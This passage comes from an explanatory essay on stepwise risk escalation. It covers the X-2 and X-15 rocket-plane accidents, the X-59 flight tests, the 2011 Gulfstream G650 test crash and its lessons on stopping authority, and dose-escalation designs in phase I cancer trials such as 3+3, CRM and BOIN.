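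This problem, called control reversal, involves the ailerons, the control surfaces that roll an aircraft. One degree of aileron produces a rolling effect *a*, but on the X-2 it also swung the nose the wrong way with an effect *b*. The aircraft then flew slightly sideways until its directional stability, *n*, balanced the swing, at a sideways angle of *b/n*. That angle produced an opposing roll of strength *d* per degree. The net roll from one degree of aileron was therefore

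a − db/n

which is positive only if *an* is greater than *bd*. If *n* falls too far, a command to roll right makes the aircraft roll left. The pilot could not correct the swing with the rudder, because the X-2 flew with its rudder locked at supersonic speed.

A turn made this worse because it required a higher angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), which also reduced *n*. The engineers told pilots to keep the angle low until they had slowed to Mach 2.4. Pete Everest, who flew the X-2 to Mach 2.87 in July, slowed to Mach 2.2 before turning home.

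Apt flew the powered part of his flight almost perfectly. The engine burned for 15 seconds longer than predicted, and he reached Mach 3.196. When it stopped, he was further from the landing site than planned, and slowing down before turning would take him further away. Two seconds later, he began a left turn. Boslaugh's *At the High Speed Flight Station* reports that Day radioed "Don't turn yet!", but Apt had already started.

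As the angle of attack rose to 5 degrees, the controls reversed. Apt applied right aileron for about seven seconds while the X-2 continued to roll left. Seventeen seconds after the turn began, the aircraft's roll rate passed 1.35 radians (about 77 degrees) per second, the rate Day calculated as critical for inertial coupling. Within about a second, the X-2 was in a supersonic spin. In the simulator, pilots had practised recovering from control reversal by pushing the nose down, but by then it was too late to do so.

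Apt later separated the nose of the aircraft, which served as an escape capsule. He still had to climb out and use his own parachute, but the capsule hit the ground before he could, and the impact killed him.

### Was the step too large?

Apt exceeded Everest's highest speed by Mach 0.33, almost exactly as much as Everest had added in July. The step was larger than planned because the engine burned longer than expected. Boslaugh and HistoryNet give a planned maximum of Mach 2.8, which Everest had already exceeded, while Day says that the Air Force wanted to reach Mach 3.

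Apt lost control of the X-2 after he raised the angle of attack while still flying much faster than Everest had when he turned. Speed alone was not the cause, since Day found that the aircraft remained stable up to Mach 3.2 at low angles of attack. Everest's flight to Mach 2.87 had tested high speed and a safe way home, but not a turn at that speed. No earlier flight had shown that the X-2 could make a turn like Apt's, and the simulator had shown that it probably could not.

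The role of Apt's inexperience is harder to judge. Day gives it little weight, because Apt flew the powered part of the flight as instructed and had already tested roll coupling in the F-100A. Boslaugh thinks Apt would probably have survived if he had known the X-2 as well as Yeager knew the X-1A. Apt did not unlock the rudder during the later inverted spin, which may have made recovery impossible.

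His inexperience also matters for the decision to turn, because a slower first flight would have let him practise gliding the X-2 home before he had to judge that distance from Mach 3. He had been in line to fly it since February, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Last Flight of the X-2* (1957), but his first flight came four days before the deadline. Day adds that most pilots distrusted the new simulator. The Air Force therefore combined in one flight a new pilot, a record speed and a danger known mainly from a simulator. The plan was safe only if Apt waited to turn, even when waiting seemed likely to leave him short of the runway.

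### The X-15

The next rocket plane, the X-15, flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968 and reached Mach 6.7 and 354,200 feet. Its first flights used two small engines that together produced about a quarter of the thrust of the engine that later replaced them.

While planning high-altitude flights on the simulator, Day found another control problem. In descents from about 200,000 feet or higher, the X-15 was barely controllable with its automatic dampers working and uncontrollable without them. The lower rudder, which the designers had added to keep the aircraft straight under power, was making it roll the wrong way. Removing the rudder helped in the simulator, but the team had little wind-tunnel data for that shape. On 4 October 1961 they therefore tried the change on a short flight to Mach 4.3, well below the aircraft's highest speed. They gathered wind-tunnel data for another 11 months before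 adopting the new shape for the rest of the programme.

The X-15 programme's only fatal flight, on 15 November 1967, was planned within speeds and altitudes the aircraft had already reached. Michael Adams climbed to about 266,000 feet, far below the altitude record that Walker had set four years earlier. An electrical disturbance affected the controls, and the aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams apparently misread an instrument and turned the aircraft further off. It entered a spin at about Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin, but the automatic control system then drove the aircraft into a severe pitching oscillation, and it broke up. Earlier flights had shown that the X-15 could return from this altitude, but not that it could do so with these faults and so far off its heading.

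### The X-59

By 28 April 2026, the X-59 had reached about Mach 0.95 and 43,000 feet, according to Lockheed Martin's *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026). The team then kept the aircraft below Mach 1 for more than five weeks. It had made 16 flights by mid-May, according to AIAA's *NASA Accelerates X-59 Flight Campaign Ahead of First Supersonic Test* (2026).

On the X-59's first supersonic flight, on 5 June, the team studied how the aircraft handled below and above Mach 1, according to AIN's *NASA’s X-59 Demonstrator Goes Supersonic* (2026). A week later it reached its design speed of Mach 1.4, less than eight months after its first flight.

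The X-59's step from about Mach 0.95 to 1.1 was several times larger than most of Yeager's steps in 1947. But Yeager was flying at speeds for which wind tunnels could not yet provide reliable data. Engineers have since learned to test models at those speeds, so the X-59 team could check the larger step against predictions before anyone flew it.

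## The Gulfstream G650 accident of 2011: missed warnings and the authority to stop

On 2 April 2011, a Gulfstream G650, a twin-engined business jet still in testing, stalled as it lifted off a runway at Roswell, New Mexico. Its right wingtip hit the ground, and the aircraft slid into a concrete structure and burned. The two pilots and two flight test engineers on board survived the impact but died in the fire. The G650 had already stalled in the same way on two earlier test flights, whereas the danger in the X-2 had been known mainly from a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated why neither stall had stopped the programme and published its findings in *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012).

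### A target speed the aircraft could not meet

Gulfstream was measuring how much runway the G650 needed if an engine failed during take-off. The pilots reduced one engine to idle on the runway, raised the nose at a set speed and climbed away on the other engine. The most important speed was V2, which the aircraft should reach by the time it is 35 feet up. A lower V2 means a shorter take-off, and Gulfstream had guaranteed a take-off distance of 6,000 feet at sea level.

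Regulations set a minimum for V2, which was 1.2 times the stall speed until 2002, when the FAA redefined the stall speed and changed the factor to 1.13. Gulfstream chose the legal minimum as the G650's V2 and worked backwards to the speeds for raising the nose and lifting off. It had used this method on an earlier jet, the GIV, whose lowest possible lift-off speeds led to a V2 slightly below the minimum. Gulfstream assumed the same would be true of the G650 and did not check the speeds in a simulation.

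The assumption was wrong. The target V2 on the last flight was 135 knots, but Gulfstream recalculated it as 150 knots after the crash. If 135 knots was exactly 1.13 times the stall speed, the stall speed was about 119 knots and the new target was about 1.26 times that.

In testing, the G650 kept exceeding V2, its target speed at a height of 35 feet. On 13 February 2011, a team tried to fix this by changing how the pilot raised the nose. An abrupt pull of 70 to 75 pounds on the control column worked best, but the aircraft was still about 3 knots too fast, and the legal maximum pull was 75 pounds. During that flight, the lead flight test engineer said that pulling harder would make things worse. The pilot agreed, "unless you make your V2 faster". According to the NTSB, nobody formally considered raising the target speed.

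Dynamic pressure is 19 per cent lower at 135 knots than at 150, so the wing has to produce 23 per cent more lift per unit of pressure. With the same flap setting, it can only do this at a higher angle of attack. By trying to fly more slowly, the team was therefore raising the angle of attack close to the ground, without having planned this as an escalation or chosen the size of the steps.

### Why a wing stalls earlier near the ground

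A wing stalls when its angle of attack is so steep that air stops following its upper surface. The wing pushes air downwards, which slightly reduces the angle at which the oncoming air meets it. Near the ground there is less room for this downward flow, so the wing produces more lift at a given angle but also stalls at a smaller angle. For the G650, this ground effect is negligible above about 100 feet, roughly its wingspan.

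Gulfstream had estimated from wind-tunnel tests and earlier aircraft that the stall angle was 2° lower near the ground than in free air. In March 2011, the lead engineer reduced this correction to 1.6°. He appears to have assumed that the wing's maximum lift was the same near the ground as in free air but occurred at a smaller angle. Some technical papers supported this assumption. But the G650's maximum lift was lower near the ground, and calculations after the crash gave a correction of up to 3.25° for the flap setting used on the last flight.

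The error carried over into the limits that the team relied on. The main stall warning was a device that shook the control column, and Gulfstream set it at a percentage of the usable range of angles. On 7 March the company raised that setting from 85 to 90 per cent, because the shaker kept going off and spoiling test runs. These are the angles for the last flight:

| | Angle of attack |
|---|---|
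| Stall in free air | 14.7° |
| Gulfstream's estimate of the stall near the ground | 13.1° |
| Stall warning at the 90 per cent setting | 12.3° |
| Stall warning at the old 85 per cent setting | 11.6° |
| Actual stall | 11.2° |

Even the old setting would have given a warning only after the wing had stalled.

### Two rolls and two explanations

On 16 November 2010, a pilot was testing the lowest speed at which the G650 could leave the ground. He was aiming for a pitch (the angle of the nose above the horizon) of 9° to 10° and overshot by 3°. Just after lift-off the aircraft rolled 8° to the right, and the other pilot pushed the nose down to recover. The crew immediately repeated the test without trouble. The team concluded that the pilot had raised the nose too far, and decided that pilots should work up to such tests through easier ones. At a briefing later that month, the pilot's data showed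 a maximum angle of attack of 11.5°. Gulfstream had estimated that the aircraft would stall at 12.2° in that test, and nobody at the briefing considered whether it had stalled at a lower angle.

On 14 March 2011, another pilot was practising a take-off with one engine at idle and tried to copy the hard pull from February. Pitch reached 12°, and about a second later the aircraft again rolled 8° to the right. This time the pilots said in the cockpit that it had stalled, and the lead engineer worried that they were right. But the angle of attack had been about 11.5°, and he believed that a stall near the ground would not happen below 13°. He and a senior test pilot therefore decided that flying slightly sideways had disturbed the aircraft. They thought the roll was worse because the yaw damper, a system that limits side-to-side swinging, was switched off, so they postponed further take-off tests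 of this kind until it was working.

Analysis after the crash showed that the right wing had stalled both times, at 11.6° in November and 11.0° in March. The earlier explanations were plausible because they were partly true. The pilots had raised the nose too far, and in March the yaw damper was off. But each explanation accounted for only one roll, even though two pilots flying different tests had experienced the same roll to the same side, just after lift-off and at nearly the same angle of attack. In March, the team also used its estimate of the stall angle to dismiss evidence that the estimate was wrong. Ten days later, the lead engineer presented his revised correction, which moved the estimate further from the true angle.

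Gulfstream had thoroughly investigated similar rolls on two earlier aircraft. One aircraft's wingtip struck the runway, and the other aircraft landed hard. Both rolls happened during certification flights, and the company's chief test pilot suggested that the FAA's involvement might explain the extra attention. The two G650 rolls happened on company flights and did no damage. The NTSB found that data from these two rolls would have been enough to work out the real stall angle before the accident.

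### The twelve take-offs of 2 April

Before testing resumed, the lead engineer reduced the target pitch for some take-offs from 10° to 9°, partly to stay away from the angles at which the rolls had occurred. He also told the team to abandon a run if pitch reached 11° early in the take-off. At 9°, the aircraft needed about 4 knots more to lift off, but nobody raised the target speeds to match. The lower target pitch also made V2 even harder to achieve.

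The first eleven take-offs that morning were between 4 and 12 knots too fast. The pilot disliked the abrupt pull and used a smoother one. He then tried to keep the speed down by pausing for less time at 9° before raising the nose further. On the tenth run, the nose passed 9° before the aircraft left the ground and reached 11° half a second after lift-off. An engineer on the ground radioed that pitch was "a little high". The pilot explained that he was trying to meet the target speed, and the tests continued. The NTSB thinks a pause of about one second at just over 11° probably prevented a stall on that run.

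The eleventh run was 9 knots too fast, and after landing, the crew settled on the next one in less than a minute. The lead engineer asked what the team in the ground trailer thought of the run, and the pilot suggested repeating it with less of a pause. The team told them to stand by. Twenty-two seconds later the co-pilot asked the control tower for permission to take off again. The team's next message, mostly unintelligible on the recording, came about five seconds after that.

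On the twelfth run, the pilot did not pause at 9°. The right wing stalled at 11.2°, a fraction of a second after the aircraft left the ground. The column began to shake 1.7 seconds later, at about the same time as the wingtip hit the runway. The pilot pushed the nose down and the shaking stopped, which suggested that the stall had ended, but the aircraft was still stalled.

A correct stall warning might not have helped much at that point. With a 3.25° correction for ground effect and the extra 1° margin Gulfstream later required, the column would have started shaking at about 10.5°. The angle of attack rose from about 10° to 11.2° in half a second, so the pilot would have had about a third of a second to react. The correct stall angle would have been more useful during planning, because it would have shown how little margin the target speeds left before a stall. The NTSB notes that a team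 can do these tests safely without knowing the exact stall angle, as long as its speeds are right.

### Who decides on the next test point

Flight-test teams divide the go/no-go decision among several people. Before a flight, a hazard analysis lists what could go wrong and how to prevent it, and a safety review board examines the plan. Engineers then write test cards, which tell the crew how to fly each test point. At Edwards Air Force Base, a major US military test centre, the cards must include the limits, the go/no-go criteria and the conditions for stopping, according to the base's *Test Control and Conduct* (2019). The cards for riskier tests need a more senior commander's signature.

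During the flight, a test conductor clears the crew to move from one test point to the next and can end a point if the data look wrong. A test director supervises the control room and can end the whole mission. The pilot can also stop for any reason of flight safety, and anyone else on the team can recommend stopping. One person with authority can therefore stop the test even if the others want to continue. In an example from the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Tutorial Flight Test Crew Resource Management Part 2*, the control room told a pilot that his home airfield had lost its emergency cover. The team asked whether he was comfortable continuing, because safety was ultimately his decision.

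The words for stopping vary, so teams have to agree on them before a flight. At Edwards, "terminate" ends a test point that will not give useful results, "abort" tells the crew to begin a planned recovery immediately, and "knock-it-off" warns of a dangerous situation. In *Telemetry Control Room and Radio Communications*, a guide from the Society of Flight Test Engineers, "knock it off" is a routine stop and "terminate" is an instruction to destroy or disable the vehicle.

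Gulfstream had most of these checks, but each had a gap:

| Check | Who was responsible at Gulfstream | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The lead flight test engineer presented it | It rated the tests high-risk but left out stalls near the ground and uncommanded rolls |
| Safety review board | About 30 people, chaired by the director of flight test and the vice president of flight operations | It met in October 2010 but not after either roll |
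| Test cards | The lead engineer | They did not say how long the 9° target applied, and left out the 11° limit |
| Test conductor | The lead engineer, on board the aircraft | He was also monitoring the flight controls |
| Ground monitoring | Five people in a trailer, led by an engineer who reported to the test conductor | Nobody was assigned to watch pitch or angle of attack |
| Pilot | The pilot in command | He probably relied on a stall warning that was set too high |

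The lead engineer was responsible for much of this and was also leading the effort to meet the target speed, so the person best placed to stop a test was also trying to make it succeed. He also analysed the results and wrote the reports, although Gulfstream's manual, last updated in 1998, assigned that work to someone else. About a week before the crash, he finished a draft report on the November tests. The group that calculated the target speeds did not review it until a month after the crash, though the data in it could have shown them that the speeds were too low.

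The 11° limit failed as a stopping rule because people disagreed about when it applied. The nose has to rise above 11° at some point in the climb. Two of the company's test pilots thought they could exceed the initial target before lift-off if they needed to, while the performance engineers thought the pilots had to wait until the aircraft was off the ground. When pitch reached 11° on the tenth run, nobody called for a stop.

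According to the aviation website Code7700, the lesson is that pilots sometimes have to step forward and say no. The pilot at Roswell had the authority to say no, but the information he had been given suggested that the wing was still about 2° below the stall when it stalled. He needed a correct limit, or somebody on the ground watching the angle of attack for him, to know that he should use that authority.

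One European manufacturer has people other than the flight crew decide whether to expand the envelope. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Test Plan/Card Creation and Approval* describes how a group of senior pilots and engineers reviews the data after each envelope-expansion flight and makes a recommendation to the director of flight test, who approves the next step. This takes longer than deciding on the runway, but it gives people who are not trying to complete the day's tests a chance to notice a pattern.

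### Schedule pressure

Gulfstream had publicly promised to have the G650 certified by the end of September 2011. If it missed the deadline, the aircraft would have to meet newer safety rules. The lead engineer for the whole G650 programme told senior managers that the schedule had no room for delays, and they said they accepted the risk. One director told investigators that managers had avoided extending the schedule because people would then "take it a little bit easier".

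On 31 March 2011, two days before the crash, the FAA wrote to Gulfstream that the company's pace had "proven to be unrealistic". But the agency's formal authority to halt an unsafe test covered only certification flights, not Gulfstream's own development flights. Gulfstream's senior managers could have stopped those, but the director of flight test learned of the March roll only a few days before the crash, and the vice president in charge of the G650 had heard of neither roll.

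The NTSB headlined its press release *Aggressive Test Flight Schedule, Overlooked Errors Led to Stall and Crash*. In its formal finding, it said the probable cause was the incorrect speeds, the team's increasingly aggressive attempts to meet them and the poor investigation of the earlier rolls. It listed management of the programme, including the schedule, as a contributing factor. The Board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, said, "Deadlines are essential motivators, but safety must always trump schedule" (AIN, 2012).

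Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed. It conceded that its ambitious schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions. The evidence that schedule pressure contributed is strongest for the decision to resume take-off tests before anyone had checked the target speeds against the November data. It is weaker for the original mistake in those speeds, which came from reusing an old method and could also have happened in a slower programme.

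### What changed afterwards

Gulfstream suspended its take-off tests until December 2011. It used a simulation to calculate new speeds and changed the stall warning to account for height above the ground. It also began comparing each take-off with a simulation at the test site, and would stop testing if it could not explain a difference. A new safety officer reported directly to the company's president. Gulfstream still planned to meet its 6,000-foot guarantee, partly by increasing engine thrust by 5 per cent. The G650 received its certificate on 7 September 2012, about a year after the original deadline.

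The NTSB also asked the Flight Test Safety Committee, a joint body of professional societies, to write guidance for manufacturers. The committee's initial response, *NTSB Recommendations A-12-59/A-12-60/A-12-61* (2014), still listed all three of the Board's requests to it as open. Its *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) came out almost six years after the crash. It recommends "control gates", planned reviews where experts compare results with predictions before the team begins any test that depends on them. A gate before 2 April could have made someone check the target speeds against the November results.

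The guidance also recommends a defined process for recalling the safety review board when an unexpected event occurs. Any member of the team should be able to stop a test without fear of punishment, and must do so if they doubt the safety margin. An independent safety officer should also have the authority to stop testing. Manufacturers can choose whether to adopt these recommendations.

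## Raising the dose in cancer trials: the 3+3 rule and its successors

The G650 team at Roswell had never agreed when its 11° limit applied, but most cancer trials leave less room for argument. The protocol defines in advance what counts as a severe side effect, the investigators count the patients who have had one, and a written rule determines whether they raise the dose or stop. Unlike a flutter team, which hopes to finish testing without encountering flutter, the investigators in a traditional cancer trial keep raising the dose until it seriously harms some of the patients.

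### Why the trials look for harm

Chemotherapy drugs damage healthy cells as well as tumours. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) explains that investigators therefore test them on cancer patients, many of whom no longer respond to standard treatment, rather than on healthy volunteers. A dose that is too low probably won't help these patients. Raising the dose tends to increase both the effect on the tumour and the harm to the patient, so investigators look for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the highest dose with an acceptable risk of severe side effects, and use it in later trials.

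A dose-limiting toxicity is a side effect severe enough to count against raising the dose. Doctors grade side effects from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), and those that qualify are usually grade 3 or above. *A phase I clinical trial of dose escalation of lobaplatin*, which tested a platinum-based drug, classed severe falls in blood cell counts and most other side effects of grade 3 or above as dose-limiting, but not nausea, vomiting, fatigue or hair loss.

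The definition also needs an observation window, because investigators can't wait indefinitely before treating the next group. The window is usually the first cycle of treatment, which often lasts three or four weeks. In the lobaplatin trial, it lasted until the third cycle began.

The starting dose is typically a tenth of the dose that kills 10 per cent of animals, according to *A Population-Based Clinical Trial of Irinotecan and Carboplatin*. The vamorolone trial, in healthy men, instead based its starting dose on a dose that was harmless in animals.

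### The 3+3 rule

The most common way of deciding when to go up is the 3+3 rule. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace it to a pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972. In the version they describe, patients start treatment one at a time, at least a week apart. The rule works as follows:

1. Treat three patients at the current dose.
2. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, go up to the next dose and return to step 1.
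3. If two or three have one, stop.
4. If exactly one has one, treat three more patients at the same dose. Go up if none of the new patients has a dose-limiting toxicity, and otherwise stop.
5. After stopping, take the next lower dose as the MTD. Many trials first make sure that six patients have received it.

Investigators choose the size of the steps separately. They often use the "modified Fibonacci" sequence, in which the dose rises by 100 per cent, then 67, 50 and 40 per cent, and by 33 per cent from then on. Starting from 10 mg, that gives 20, 33, 50, 70, 93 and 124 mg. The biggest relative steps come first, when the dose is probably far below the harmful range. The later steps of 33 per cent can be safe even when a much smaller increase in dose separates the first warning signs from severe harm.

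Trials use the name "modified Fibonacci" for many different dosing plans. Penel and Kramar (2012) reviewed 81 trials in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?* and found that 13 of them had at least one step much larger than the sequence allows. The definition also varies, and Penel and Kramar's version leaves out the 40 per cent step. They recommend that investigators stop using the term and list the doses.

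### What three patients can show

Suppose that a dose causes a dose-limiting toxicity in a proportion *p* of patients. The trial goes up if none of the first three has one, or if exactly one does and the next three are all free of it. The chance of going up is therefore

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

where the 3 appears because any of the first three patients could be the one affected.

| True toxicity rate at the current dose | Chance of going up |
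|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.71 |
| 33% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.17 |

Under the 3+3 rule, about one trial in six would escalate past a dose that seriously harms half of all patients, and about one in eleven would stop at a dose that seriously harms only one patient in ten. The rule is also quite poor at distinguishing a harm rate of 20 per cent from one of 33 per cent, although many doctors would accept the first and not the second.

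Three patients are too few to estimate a toxicity rate precisely. If one of three patients has a dose-limiting toxicity, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8 to 90.6 per cent, as Jaki and colleagues point out. Seeing no such toxicity in three patients is also weak evidence of a low rate, because this would happen 5 per cent of the time even if the true rate were 63 per cent.

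The 3+3 rule also often picks a dose that is too low. *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, a paper on kidney disease, simulates a drug with true toxicity rates of 0, 30, 40 and 60 per cent at four doses, where 30 per cent is the target. In half of the simulated trials, the rule picked the lowest dose, which never causes a dose-limiting toxicity. This follows from the formula, which gives a trial a 0.49 chance of getting past a dose with a toxicity rate of 30 per cent.

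The rule protects patients better over several steps than at any one of them. A trial has only about a 7 per cent chance of passing both a dose that causes severe side effects in 33 per cent of patients and a next dose that causes them in 50 per cent. But this protection depends on toxicity rising gradually. If the rate jumps from 20 to 71 per cent in one step, about two of the first three patients at the higher dose will have a severe side effect. The rule limits how many more people receive that dose, but only after those three have been treated.

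### The continual reassessment method

Under the 3+3 rule, each decision depends only on the results from patients at the current dose. The continual reassessment method (CRM), which statisticians proposed in 1990, uses data from every patient treated so far. It assumes a curve linking dose to toxicity, and investigators update the curve after each cohort. The next cohort gets the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to a chosen target.

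In the version that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues tested, the toxicity rate at dose *i* is

pᵢ^exp(α)

where pᵢ is an initial guess for that dose and α is a single unknown number. If α is zero, the guesses are right. A positive α makes every dose safer than expected, and a negative one makes every dose more toxic. Before the trial, α has a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on zero, and the results shift that distribution.

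A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that the initial guesses for four doses are 5, 10, 20 and 35 per cent, and that exp(α) can only be 0.5, 1 or 2, with equal probability. At dose 3 these exponents give toxicity rates of 45, 20 and 4 per cent. After each cohort, the investigators multiply the probability of each curve by how likely that curve made the observed result, then rescale the three probabilities so that they add up to 1. The weighted average of the curves gives the new estimates. With a target of 20 per cent, a trial might go like this:

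| Latest result | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 9% | 14% | 23% | 35% | 1 |
| 0 of 3 at dose 1 | 6% | 11% | 18% | 30% | 2 |
| 0 of 3 at dose 2 | 4% | 7% | 13% | 24% | 3 |
| 2 of 3 at dose 3 | 12% | 19% | 30% | 45% | 2 |

After the second cohort, dose 4 has the estimated toxicity risk closest to 20 per cent, but trials normally forbid skipping an untested dose, so the next patients get dose 3. When two of them have a dose-limiting toxicity, the probability of the most toxic curve rises from 9 to 44 per cent. The estimated risk at dose 2 rises from 7 to 19 per cent, even though no patient at that dose had a dose-limiting toxicity. A 3+3 trial would also return to dose 2, but the 3+3 rule doesn't use the results at dose 3 to estimate the risk at dose 2.

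The method's early decisions depend heavily on the assumed curve, which is a weakness. Clinicians also find the method harder to check than a rule they can apply by counting.

### BOIN

The Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN, is a compromise. Investigators choose a target toxicity rate φ, a lower rate φ₁ that would mean the dose is too weak, and a higher rate φ₂ that would mean it is too toxic. *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* gives the two boundaries that follow from these choices:

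λₑ = log[(1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)] / log[φ(1 − φ₁)/(φ₁(1 − φ))]

λ_d = log[(1 − φ)/(1 − φ₂)] / log[φ₂(1 − φ)/(φ(1 − φ₂))]

The first boundary is the observed rate that φ₁ and φ would explain equally well, and the second is the same for φ and φ₂. The dose goes up if the observed rate is at or below λₑ, goes down if it is above λ_d, and otherwise stays the same. With a target of 30 per cent and outer rates of 18 and 42 per cent, the boundaries are 23.6 and 35.9 per cent. The team can turn them into a table before the trial begins:

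| Patients treated at this dose | Go up | Stay | Go down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 toxicities | 1 | 2 or more |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 or more |

Suppose two of the first three patients at a dose have a dose-limiting toxicity. That rate is 67 per cent, so the next three patients get the dose below. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, the trial returns to the higher dose and treats three more people. If they have none either, the rate at that dose falls to two in six, or 33 per cent, and the trial stays there. A 3+3 trial would have ruled out the higher dose after the first three patients, even if their results were bad luck. Returning to the higher dose exposes more people to a dose that has already harmed two patients, so trials usually add a rule that permanently closes a dose once the evidence against it is strong enough.

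### How well the methods work

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated trials on three toxicity curves. On each curve the right dose had a toxicity rate of 20 per cent, but the next dose up ranged from slightly worse to very much worse. The last three columns give the percentage of trials that picked the right dose:

| Toxicity rate one dose higher | 3+3 | BOIN | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 68 | 72 | 76 |
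| 42% | 49 | 59 | 74 |
| 34% | 37 | 40 | 54 |

The CRM did best every time, and every method did worse when neighbouring doses were hard to tell apart. The comparison somewhat favours the newer methods, because their trials enrolled 21 to 24 patients, while the 3+3 trials averaged 13 to 15. Under 3+3, 18 to 24 per cent of patients received too high a dose, compared with 9 to 16 per cent under the other two methods. That is roughly two to four people per trial under any of the three.

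A faster method in the same study did much worse. It gave each dose to a single patient until the first dose-limiting toxicity, then switched to 3+3. The trials typically needed only six to eight patients, but 43 to 49 per cent of those patients received too high a dose.

The CRM can also lose its advantage when there are few doses. Hinsley, in *Selected Abstracts from the 2019 NCRI Cancer Conference*, simulated trials with three dose levels. The 3+3 rule selected the right dose 46 per cent of the time on average, and the CRM 36 to 49 per cent, depending on the initial guesses and the cohort size.

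Real trials provide less evidence, because nobody knows the true toxicity rates. *Session 1B Slides* (2024), from an American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) workshop, cite a review of 172 published trials. Trials that used a model took 26 months on average, against 36 for the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Dose-limiting toxicities were about equally common, at 13 and 14 per cent of patients. The newer methods therefore look no more dangerous, but the evidence that they are better still comes mostly from simulations.

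### When the highest tolerable dose is the wrong one

All three methods can find an MTD accurately and still lead to a bad dose. Many newer cancer drugs are targeted therapies, which act on a molecule that the tumour depends on. Once a drug has bound nearly all of that molecule, a higher dose adds little. In the simplest model of binding, receptor occupancy, the share of target molecules bound by the drug, is C/(C + K), where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that binds half of them. If C is nine times K, occupancy is 90 per cent. Doubling the concentration raises occupancy only to about 95 per cent, but it also doubles the amount of drug available to act elsewhere in the body.

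Patients also take these drugs for months or years, so a side effect that is bearable for three weeks may become a reason to stop treatment. *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of persistent grade 1 or 2 diarrhoea, which would not normally count as a dose-limiting toxicity. Some targeted drugs never reach an MTD in the trial, and developers have then often taken forward the highest dose they tested.

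According to AACR's *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology* (2025), nearly half of the patients in late-stage trials of small-molecule targeted drugs needed a lower dose because of side effects. The FDA has required further dosing studies for more than half of recently approved cancer drugs. Trials using the 3+3 rule measured severe harm in the first few weeks, but the doctors who later prescribed the drugs needed to know what patients could tolerate for a year, so these figures don't show that the rule miscounted toxicities.

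### Side effects that come after the window

A short observation window also makes the 3+3 rule less protective. Suppose a dose causes a severe side effect in 30 per cent of patients, spread evenly over 24 weeks. A four-week window would catch only a sixth of these cases, so the rate would appear to be 5 per cent. The trial would then have a 97 per cent chance of moving to a higher dose, instead of 49 per cent. Outside cancer research, delayed toxicity has killed trial participants.

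Waiting 24 weeks at each of six doses would take almost three years. Time-to-event designs try to avoid this wait by counting patients whose follow-up is incomplete as fractions. A patient who has gone 6 weeks without a severe side effect counts as a quarter of a patient who has gone all 24 without one. Three such patients followed for 6, 12 and 18 weeks would together count as one and a half. Investigators can enter these fractions into the CRM and treat new patients while earlier ones are still being followed. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* describes TITE-BOIN, which similarly incorporates total follow-up time into the BOIN boundaries.

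Partial credit works only if the assumed timing is roughly right. If the side effect always appears in week 20, a patient at week 6 has provided no information about it but still counts as a quarter of a safe outcome. The calculation then overstates the evidence for escalation, and only a longer wait would help.

Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, found more than a hundred papers proposing designs for late toxicity, but only four designs that used patients' own reports of side effects to choose the dose.

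### Project Optimus and current practice

The FDA began Project Optimus in 2021 to move cancer trials away from the MTD and towards a dose that balances benefit and harm. Its 2024 guidance recommends comparing several doses before approval, preferably with patients randomly assigned to them. It suggests backfilling, which means adding patients at lower doses that look promising while escalation continues. The guidance also recommends that protocols specify in advance what will happen if too many patients have serious reactions or need their dose reduced. The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA can put a trial on hold if the developer has not justified the dose.

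Use of the 3+3 rule has declined, though how far depends on which trials are counted. About 97 per cent of phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used it, according to a survey that Jaki and colleagues cite. Riviere and colleagues report 74 per cent for trials from 2020 to 2022. In a set of industry protocols from 2021 to 2024, 40 per cent used 3+3 and 32 per cent used BOIN. Yet AACR wrote in October 2025 that most first-in-human cancer trials used 3+3. Industry may be moving away from 3+3 faster than the rest of the field.

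Subbiah and Deepak Bhamidipati, who co-wrote the study of industry protocols, differ in how they describe its other main result, on how many trials planned to optimise the dose. Subbiah says in *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials* that 30 per cent of the 367 trials included such a plan. Bhamidipati told Targeted Oncology (2025) that the share of protocols with one rose from less than 20 per cent in 2021 to the vast majority in 2024. The 30 per cent may be an average over all four years.

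BOIN probably spread faster than the CRM because it is easier to use and because the FDA declared it fit for purpose in December 2021. Riviere and colleagues think the FDA's endorsement may have helped, but they can't separate its effect from that of convenient software. Only about half of the papers that propose new methods still offer code or a tool for using them.

Choosing among the methods takes judgement. In *TrialDesignBench* (2026), Tang, Yang and colleagues asked five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, to recommend designs for 617 cancer trials. Given only a basic description, the models chose the experts' preferred type of design 44 per cent of the time on average. When given the experts' assessments and a decision tree, they did so 87 per cent of the time. In working through the tree, the models most often misjudged whether side effects would appear too slowly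 for the rate at which patients were joining the trial.

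## The TGN1412 trial of 2006: a first dose that was already near the maximum effect

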